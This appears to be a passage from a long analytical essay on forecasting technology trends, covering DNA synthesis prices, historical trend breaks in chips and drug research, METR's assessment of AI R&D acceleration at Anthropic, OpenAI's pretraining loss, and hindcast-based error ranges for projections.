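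In 2020 Twist's fragments had one error in every 3,000 bases and took six to nine working days. They now have one in 7,500 and take two to four days. If errors occur at random, about 61% of the copies of a 1,500-base fragment would have been perfect in 2020, and about 82% would be now. A buyer who needs a perfect copy has less sorting and waiting to do, so the cost of getting a usable gene has fallen. A chart of price per base doesn't show that drop.

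Prices have appeared to settle before. In 2014, the review *Developments in the Tools and Methodologies of Synthetic Biology* described synthesis costs as "relatively stable" but predicted that new technology would soon lower them. Two years later, Twist began selling genes made on silicon chips. A period of stable prices is therefore weak evidence that they will stay stable.

Price is also an unreliable measure of how much the technology has improved. Carlson says that DNA companies have often charged less than it cost them to make the product, sometimes until they went bankrupt, and that prices could rise if the survivors stop doing so. In its 2017 financial year, Twist had revenue of $10.8 million and lost $59.3 million. Much of that loss may have come from spending on research and expansion, so it doesn't prove that Twist sold each gene at a loss. But investors were paying for a large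 part of the company's work, and nobody can tell from the price per base how much of its fall was due to their money.

The table puts the series side by side.

| What the buyer gets | Source | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequenced human genome | NHGRI | $95 million (2001) | about $500 (2022) | 14 months |
| One base of column-made short DNA | Carlson | 15 cents (2003) | 5 cents (2017) | 9 years |
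| One base of assembled gene | Carlson | $4 (2003) | 2 cents (2017) | 22 months |
| One base of clonal gene, list price | Twist Bioscience | 9 cents (2018) | 9 cents (2026) | no fall |

### Bases per person per day

Carlson also measures how many DNA bases one person can read or write in a day using commercially available machines. This measure should suit the argument about misuse better than price does, because that argument is largely about what a few people could do without a large organisation.

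According to Carlson's table, one person could read about 422,000 bases a day in 1997 and 200 million in 2007. The number one person could write in a day rose from about 15,000 to 2.5 million. Both grew much more than the 32-fold increase that Moore's law would have given over those ten years. One machine that Carlson examined for his 2025 update can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, or about 7 trillion bases a day, and a person needs about an hour to start each run.

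The line for writing stops in 2008 because, Carlson explains, no new synthesis instruments or relevant performance figures had come out since then. He thinks productivity must have risen substantially on the machines that companies build for themselves. *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA* (Carlson, 2018) offers some evidence for this, citing an industry contact who reports that Agilent was shipping more than 30 billion bases of DNA a day. Nobody outside the company knew how many machines or people that took.

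His statement about new instruments also needs qualification. In his 2022 post he said that new machines might already be on sale and that he hadn't worked out their productivity, and CFG describes benchtop models that laboratories can buy. The line stops in 2008 because the data stop there, so it doesn't justify concluding that writing DNA stopped getting easier that year or that the earlier growth has continued to the present.

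### What a price per base leaves out

Somebody who wants to make a working organism has to pay for much more than DNA. Suppose that a project costs $100,000, of which $10,000 goes on DNA and the rest on salaries, equipment and failed attempts. If the price of DNA falls tenfold, the DNA costs $1,000 and the whole project costs $91,000. The saving is 9%. In general, if DNA makes up a share s of the total and its price falls by a factor of k, the total falls by this fraction:

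saving = s × (1 − 1/k)

The saving can never exceed s, so even free DNA would cut the cost of this project by only 10%. Each further tenfold fall also saves less. A second would save another $900, about 1% of what the project now costs.

In industry, synthetic DNA can be a far smaller share of costs. Carlson imagines a company that spends $50 million developing a product, including $50,000 on synthetic DNA. Cutting the DNA bill to $500 would save about 0.1% of the total. He expects such a company to care much more about the rest of the $50 million.

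This arithmetic assumes that people keep working in the same way, but cheap DNA can change how they work. A laboratory can order a gene instead of paying a graduate student to build it, or order and test hundreds of variants instead of trying to design the right one. In those cases cheaper DNA also saves labour, so the total cost may fall by more than the formula gives. How much more depends on the project and can't be calculated from the price per base.

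Advocates sometimes compare the past cost of a whole project with the current cost of its materials alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), one of the two organisers of the open letter, does this in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). It says that synthesising poliovirus cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and that the materials would now cost less than $1,000. Both figures may well be right, but they differ by a factor of at least 300, whereas gene prices fell roughly 50-fold from Carlson's $4 in 2003 to 7 or 9 cents today. Prices in 2002 were probably not high enough to explain the difference. The $300,000 presumably included people's time and other expenses, which the second figure leaves out. IFP says it is counting only materials, but a reader could easily conclude that the whole job has become 300 times cheaper.

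The price of DNA per base does not measure obstacles such as skill, access and law. Trials with novices test the skill barrier better than any price list. Sellers offer their list prices only to customers they are willing to serve. Laws on dangerous organisms can also stop somebody from obtaining materials or doing the work openly, whatever the DNA costs. A price trend can continue for decades without changing any of these obstacles, and a change in the law can make the work harder overnight without affecting the price.

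### Benchtop machines and AI design tools

Benchtop synthesis machines let laboratories make their own DNA instead of ordering it. CFG gives a price of about $200,000 for one model, DNA Script's Syntax. At Twist's price of 9 cents a base, the same money would buy about 2.2 million bases of clonal genes, or well over a thousand genes, and the machine's owner would still have to pay for chemicals. For most laboratories the attraction must be speed and independence, since they can make a sequence and test it the next day without waiting for a delivery. A falling price for these machines could matter a good deal to an argument about misuse. But one price can't show whether the machines are getting cheaper, and Carlson's charts have no figures for what they can produce.

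AI design tools work at an earlier stage, proposing which sequence to make. IFP reports that in 2025 researchers used Evo 2, an AI model that generates DNA sequences, to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some were different enough from any known phage to count as new species. For bacteriophages at least, this partly addresses the Congressional Research Service's caution that AI designs may not be viable.

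However, it is a milestone rather than a trend. Showing a trend would require a measure such as the share of designs that work when a laboratory builds them, tracked on the same task over several years. Neither IFP nor CFG provides one. Falling DNA prices can't substitute for this measure, because better design might lead people to order less DNA, or to test many more designs and order far more.

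CFG cites one trend in who can use the technology. A 2023 study found that advanced biotechnologies now pass from expert laboratories to skilled non-specialists in under five years, and projected that this would fall to three and a half years by 2030. This trend is more relevant to misuse than any price is, but it depends heavily on who counts as a skilled non-specialist and what they must be able to do with a technology before it counts as having passed to them. Requiring only that a technician can run a commercial kit would give a very different date from requiring that they can repair a failed experiment.

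## Deciding whether a trend will continue

A projection that by 2030 expert techniques will reach non-specialists within three and a half years depends on step 2 of the argument, that the trend will continue. More data on the same curve rarely settle whether it will, so the evidence has to come from the causes of the trend.

### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked thinkers who believed they had discovered laws of historical development. A law of nature holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular place and period, such as the growth of a country's population over two centuries. Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can explain them, but every explanation includes conditions that could change, such as a reliable food supply, and the trend lasts only as long as those conditions do. A trend that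 has lasted several hundred years can therefore end within a decade. Popper thought his opponents lacked the imagination to picture the conditions changing.

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same observations can fit conflicting predictions, however much data anyone collects. He invented the colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date and found green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's solution was that people may apply a word like "green" to unexamined cases because it has a long record of use in successful predictions. That is little help with technology, where exponential and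 S-shaped curves both have long records.

Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period. It might go on doubling for ever, or it might follow an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

| Period | Endless doubling | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
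| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

At period 8, the lowest curve is only 20% below endless doubling, too small a gap to see in data as noisy as METR's. Six periods later, the curve is lower by a factor of 17. On an S-curve, the growth rate is the original rate multiplied by 1 − x/K, where x is the current quantity and K is its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has therefore slowed by only a tenth, and by the time the slowdown is obvious, the quantity is already close to the ceiling.

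Researchers still disagree about whether the trend in AI will continue. METR inferred from its original seven-month doubling time for AI time horizons that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) replied in February that METR's data also fit an S-curve whose fastest growth has already passed. METR's later figures count against that curve, since time horizons had grown several times longer by November and were still doubling, but the figures also fit an S-curve with a higher ceiling.

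Popper's distinction suggests that a better test than fitting curves is to identify what drives the trend, then ask how long each driver can last and whether anything could replace it.

### Chips, drugs and sudden jumps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says Moore's law held for more than 50 years, but it held only because Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975.

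In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if manufacturers reduced a transistor's voltage along with its dimensions, halving its area would also halve its power use. For the next three decades, each halving let a chip hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. This ended in about 2005, because at still lower voltages transistors leaked too much current while switched off. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had risen from 5 million in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 3.8 billion in its Pentium 4 of 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, desktop processors would have passed 600 billion cycles a second by 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 billion.

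Transistor counts kept climbing anyway. That Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, a doubling every 1.9 years, although nearly a third of those doublings came from making the chip itself larger. Manufacturers had found another use for extra transistors, putting several processors on one chip, so customers kept paying for the research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for decades, but somebody in 2004 who expected both to keep rising would have been wrong about clock speeds.

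Drug research became less productive even as its tools improved. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades, the number of candidate molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues attributed the decline to causes including stricter regulators and a growing stock of good, cheap older drugs that every new one had to beat, neither of which faster laboratory tools removed.

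Scannell and other colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that approvals per dollar had started to recover around 2010. The decline had 60 years of data behind it, but it ended two years before the paper that gave the law its name.

Progress can also jump far above its previous trend. In a 2020 survey of 37 technological trends, the research group AI Impacts found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. One was the atomic bomb. Chemists had been making explosives slightly more powerful for centuries, and extrapolating from their results would not have predicted the bomb. Physicists could see the possibility in 1939 because they understood fission, a different mechanism. AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its survey greatly overstates how common they are, but it does show that a smooth record can't rule out a jump.

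### What drives AI progress

Computing power is the easiest driver to measure. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in training was growing about 3.5-fold a year, with spending accounting for a factor of 2.6 and cheaper computing for a factor of 1.35. If spending stayed level, computing power would double every 28 months instead of every six or seven. Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long, because a company that spends $1 billion on training and multiplies that by 2.6 every year reaches $1 trillion in just over seven years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that the present expansion will end soon after 2030 for this reason.

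Revenue from customers can extend that period. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But total revenue can accelerate even if no single company's revenue does. Anthropic had been growing faster than OpenAI, so as its share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once there is little market share left to take. Investors' money depends partly on the trend. The Indian Express describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's chart rising, so a disappointing year on the chart could reduce the spending that sustains the trend.

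Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computers. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The task never changes, so the results give an unusually clean measure of algorithmic progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, through 82 separate improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. That figure is very uncertain, but it implies that the whole 33-fold speed-up took about 5,600 hours, less than three years of one person's working time. The results show no sign that algorithmic ideas are about to run out, although a small model may have easier improvements left than a large one.

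Data could run out sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have responded partly by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets them use the model's own attempts as new training data. This method, a form of reinforcement learning in which developers reward a model for success, helped produce the reasoning models of 2024.

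Epoch AI estimates that its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these methods spread. Of the four measures Epoch AI compared, only the one from WeirdML V2 did not accelerate. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, so the new methods should have helped less there. One exception is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if reinforcement learning was driving the acceleration.

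### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI may also be speeding up its own development by helping researchers, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about this. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, training data and computing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

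METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own capability index (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it had lasted. AI assistance also fitted the timing, since Claude had become able to write code by itself for hours at about the time progress sped up. METR tentatively estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if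 the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

That 80% is the weakest number in the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, told critics that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a road map" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

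The public evidence is mixed. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive, but these estimates came from informal polls, and METR gave them very little weight. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa calculated that under standard economic assumptions each researcher's output had more than doubled. Kwa assumed that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

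In the NanoGPT contest, by contrast, AI agents had contributed little. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to improve an already highly optimised program, and the best two made it 1% and 1.5% faster. Those models were older than the ones Anthropic was using by October. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that earlier in the year Anthropic had attributed the gains in one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research. That is consistent with METR's account, which attributes a large part of the progress in late 2025 to other causes and most of it to AI only later.

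People also disagree about the shape of the line. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, had brought a one-off jump, and that progress apart from the jump was only about 1.4 times as fast. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew the same scores in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. As in Goodman's problem, both readings fit the scores so far but their forecasts diverge, because a jump raises the level once while a steeper slope keeps adding to it.

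*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. This may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on material that Anthropic had redacted, not on the scores. That is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it could be anything from a modest speed-up to more than a doubling.

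All these figures are for tasks that are easy to grade, and METR did not know how much messier work had sped up. Infobae also reports that METR warned growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast.

METR's search for bottlenecks may be the most useful part of the assessment for step 2. METR found no limit in algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible limits changed several times during the 11 weeks. The finding also doesn't cover the second year, which matters for any precaution that takes longer than a year to prepare.

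### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published an internal measurement of its own. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers test the result on text they have kept out of training, and compute the model's loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score 0.69. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on the company's own code, or a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scores 0.91, or 40%. A recent model, which scores about 0.76, or 47%, was the first of the three to produce major results in mathematics.

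Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these scores for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure partly reflects how little had changed before. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If loss had fallen steadily from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years, it would have fallen by roughly 0.043 a year. The recent rate is less than four times that.

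Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that this is probably what happened at OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the delayed research and unused computing power produced gains together. gw treats this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is certainly right. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

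Any forecast depends heavily on why loss has recently been falling faster. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent rate, about 17 months at the long-run average and nearly three years at the old rate. A backlog of research can be used up only once, so if gw is right, the recent rate should not last unless something else sustains it, possibly AI's help with research.

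The measurement may be flawed too. GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and thezvi notes that the published scores may not correct for this. That could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but it can't easily explain the bend because OpenAI made the change well before 2026. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact.

### A forecast of slower growth

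*METR Time Horizons* had predicted nearly the opposite. When it appeared in early 2026, time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, and its author's best guess was that the pace would slow back to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

The forecast relied on a kind of growth that could continue for only a limited time. Companies had been multiplying the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which added little to the total while reinforcement learning was a small part of it. If pretraining takes 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning takes 1, raising reinforcement learning to 10 increases the total by only 9%. Another tenfold rise, to 100, nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by five and a half. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than a company's whole budget. The author expected companies to reach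 this stage within about a year.

By November 2026 the slowdown had not arrived. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace that the forecaster had expected to end. The forecast has done badly so far, but it also covers 2027 and could still come true, and METR's change of tasks makes the comparison imperfect.

The argument about reinforcement learning may have been sound, but it assumed that nothing would replace reinforcement learning as a driver of progress. The recovery in pretraining and AI's help with research are both plausible replacements. The author acknowledged that AI might speed up research, but expected the pace to double only when models had time horizons of about six months, in early 2028. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of little more than a day.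 The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is so large that the forecast probably put the effect too late.

### How a trend breaks

Feedback can bend an exponential trend in either direction. Suppose that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

T = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months (d) and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 36 months when r is 1, 23 months when r is 0.9, and 57 months when r is 1.1. After two doublings, the faster and slower trends each differ from the steady one by only about 11 days, which no existing measure could detect. Rodriguez imagines an extreme version in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, where r is 0.5.

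Two opposing effects determine whether r is above or below 1. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but each further advance may take more research than the last, as it did with chips. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. METR's finding at Anthropic makes sustained acceleration more plausible, but one rise in the pace doesn't show that further rises will follow.

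Physical limits are a reason to expect a trend to slow, but people seldom know exactly where they are. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every line of a programmer's code, and OpenAI doesn't know the lowest achievable value. If it were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be nearly half of the improvement that was possible after GPT-4. If it were 0.3, the fall would be about a quarter. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten near the minimum, but thinks that smaller gains there will mean larger leaps in intelligence. A flattening curve would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped becoming more capable, just as flat clock speeds were poor evidence that chips had stopped improving.

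People can also slow a trend on purpose. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, and a warning based on a trend is meant to have this influence. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing, which thezvi quotes, that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

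OpenAI has proposed a shared limit on loss and other measurements that developers would not cross until they had better ways of monitoring their models. If developers kept to such a limit, the curve would flatten even though computing power, data and ideas were still available. A forecaster looking only at the curve could mistake this for a natural ceiling and conclude that the limit had never been necessary.

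## Putting an error range on a projection

Someone can have good reasons to expect a trend to continue and still be badly wrong about where it will stand in five years. Researchers measure the size of such errors with a hindcast, in which they choose a past date, predict later values using only the data available then, and compare the predictions with what happened.

Carlson's gene prices give a small example of forecast error. Each base of an assembled gene cost $4 in 2003 and $1 in 2006, so a forecaster in 2006 might have expected the price to keep falling by three quarters every three years. At that rate, the price would have been 25 cents in 2009, 2.5 cents in 2014 and 0.6 cents in 2017. Carlson's figures for those years were 39 cents, 15 cents and 2 cents, so the forecasts were too low by factors of about 1.6, 6 and 3.

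A single hindcast like this is little more than an anecdote. To get a usable error range, researchers repeat the exercise for many technologies and starting dates.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports hindcasts for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. For each technology, it uses 10 to 39 years of annual data on industry output and inflation-adjusted unit cost.

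They compared several rules for predicting cost. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything the industry has ever made) doubles. If that percentage is 20%, the 200th aircraft costs 20% less than the 100th, and the 400th costs 20% less than the 200th.

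Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose that a product's cost halves every six years while its cumulative production doubles every three. The cost then halves with every two doublings of production, or falls by 29% with each one. Both laws describe the same curve, so the data can't show whether time or production is responsible.

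The difference matters if a precaution would restrict production, because the restriction would slow the fall in costs under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. Hindcasts are little help in choosing between the two, because annual production rarely dropped much in Nagy and colleagues' data.

Under every rule, errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Nagy and colleagues measured errors as logarithms, so a forecast of double the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half. The square root of this error rose by about 0.025 with each additional year. Using data up to 2009, they projected that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21. These ranges show the typical error, so the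 true cost could easily fall outside them.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. One rule, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a method forecasts well.

### A formula for the error

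Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large an error to expect. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y, which is negative when the cost is falling. The last term, n(t), is that year's shock, a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation K, which is larger for technologies whose costs change more erratically.

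In a random walk, shocks add up. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Drawing a straight line through all the past points, as METR does for time horizons, instead means treating each departure from the line as temporary. This causes an odd, sharp drop in the first year of the solar forecast from Nagy and colleagues, because panels had recently become more expensive than the line implied. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk predicted better.

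To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and extend the average of the last m yearly changes. Two things can then go wrong. New shocks arrive, one a year, and each adds K² to the variance of the error, or τK² in total. The estimated drift is also slightly off. As an average of m changes, it has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster applies it for τ years, it adds τ²K²/m. Together these give:

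error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this is the typical error in the logarithm of the cost. The first part grows in proportion to the forecast distance, and more data can't reduce it. The second part grows with the square of the distance and shrinks as the record gets longer. The two parts are equal when τ equals m, which means the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that point, most of the expected error comes from uncertainty about the past slope.

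The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 for a record of five changes and close to 1 for a long record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks were somewhat persistent, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Adding this persistence to the model brought its predicted errors into line with those of the hindcasts. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they tested in detail. This is evidence against discarding old data as soon as a trend seems to have changed.

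Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. The trends that cause the most alarm, such as those in AI and DNA sequencing, are therefore likely to have the widest error ranges.

### The formula applied to DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing had the fastest-falling cost of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond used NHGRI's inflation-adjusted cost per genome for 13 years from 2001, which gives 12 yearly changes. The drift was −0.84, a fall of about 57% a year, and K was 0.83. The data include the sudden drop of 2008, which helps explain why K is so large.

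The table shows the typical error at this K as a factor. A factor of 2 means the forecast is double or half the true cost. The table leaves out the carry-over of shocks and treats K as known.

| Years ahead | Slope known exactly | Slope from 12 yearly changes | Slope from 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 14 | 35 | 94 |

The length of the record hardly affects the error one year ahead, but ten years ahead a longer record reduces the error from 94-fold to 35-fold. By the same formula, solar panels, with a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, have a typical ten-year error of only 1.7-fold.

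In 2001 dollars, the cost of a genome fell from $95 million to about $4,000 over the 13 years. Extending the same drift to May 2022 gives a forecast of about $3. NHGRI put the actual cost at about $500, or a little over $300 in 2001 dollars, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about a hundred.

Using the formula would have given some warning of this. At that distance the standard deviation is 0.83 × √(8.6 + 8.6²/12), or about 3.2, which implies an 80% range of roughly 4 cents to $220. The true cost was somewhat above $220. Including the carry-over of shocks widens the range to about one cent to $930, which contains the true cost. That range is too wide for planning a laboratory's budget, but 13 yearly costs that include a sudden jump don't justify a narrower one.

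### Which technologies got counted

Both teams chose technologies largely because data were available, so neither had a representative sample. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data without gaps, for a product whose unit meant the same thing throughout. A technology that failed after three years, or that nobody measured, could not qualify. Many of the 66 series are for industrial chemicals, and some of those stop in 1972 because the book they came from was published that year.

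Farmer and Lafond then left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. They made that choice after seeing the whole record. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1960s didn't know whether the technology would improve, and according to Farmer and Lafond, experts' forecasts of those costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for decades. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving, and forecasts made with less certainty about that need wider ones.

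Even among the improving technologies, forecasts for more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress. There were fewer data for forecasts that long, so this bias is less certain than the general tendency of errors to grow the further ahead a forecast looks.

The hindcasts also used cost data, while METR's record is of AI time horizons and covers less than eight years. The formula may still be a reasonable guide to how errors build up in a short, fast trend, but nobody has tested it on AI benchmarks the way Farmer and Lafond tested it on solar panels and polystyrene.

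### Projecting the AI time horizon

In March 2025, the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour. On 20 November 2026, 610 days later, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A forecaster who started from one hour and assumed a doubling time of d days would have projected 2^(610/d) hours. The table gives this projection for the seven-month doubling time of March 2025 and for the five doubling times that METR listed in January 2026. The last column gives the range of projections implied by METR's confidence interval for the doubling time, where METR gave one.

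| Doubling time | What METR fitted | Projected horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019, as published in March 2025 | 7 hours | |
| 196 days | Models since 2019, original tasks, updated | 9 hours | 7 to 14 hours |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, original tasks | 13 hours | 7 to 27 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | 25 hours | 14 to 52 hours |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, original tasks | 48 hours | |
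| 89 days | Models since 2024, revised tasks | 116 hours | |

All six rates describe the same technology, but their projections range from 7 to 116 hours. The 131-day rate comes very close to the result, but METR calculated it about halfway through the 610 days, using data that already included Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It is not a proper hindcast, because it was fitted partly on the period it is supposed to predict. The other rates from January 2026 have the same problem. The seven-month rate is the only one in the table that METR had published at the start of the period, and its projection was too low by a factor of almost four.

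A cleaner test of the later rates is to project one year ahead from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The 131-day rate gives about 34 hours, and the 196-day rate gives about 18. The reported figure is 27 hours, so the 131-day rate looks slightly too fast and the long-run 196-day rate too slow.

The main difference between the 165-day and 131-day rates is that METR had revised its task set, and this alone moved the projection from 13 hours to 25. The 27-hour outcome comes from yet another set, with new and harder tasks. If replacing some of the tasks could nearly double a projection, it could presumably move the outcome by a similar amount.

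The ranges in the last column are also too narrow to be forecasts. METR says its intervals describe how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. They cover uncertainty about the past slope, which corresponds to the τ²/m part of Farmer and Lafond's formula, but not the shocks that arrive after the forecast.

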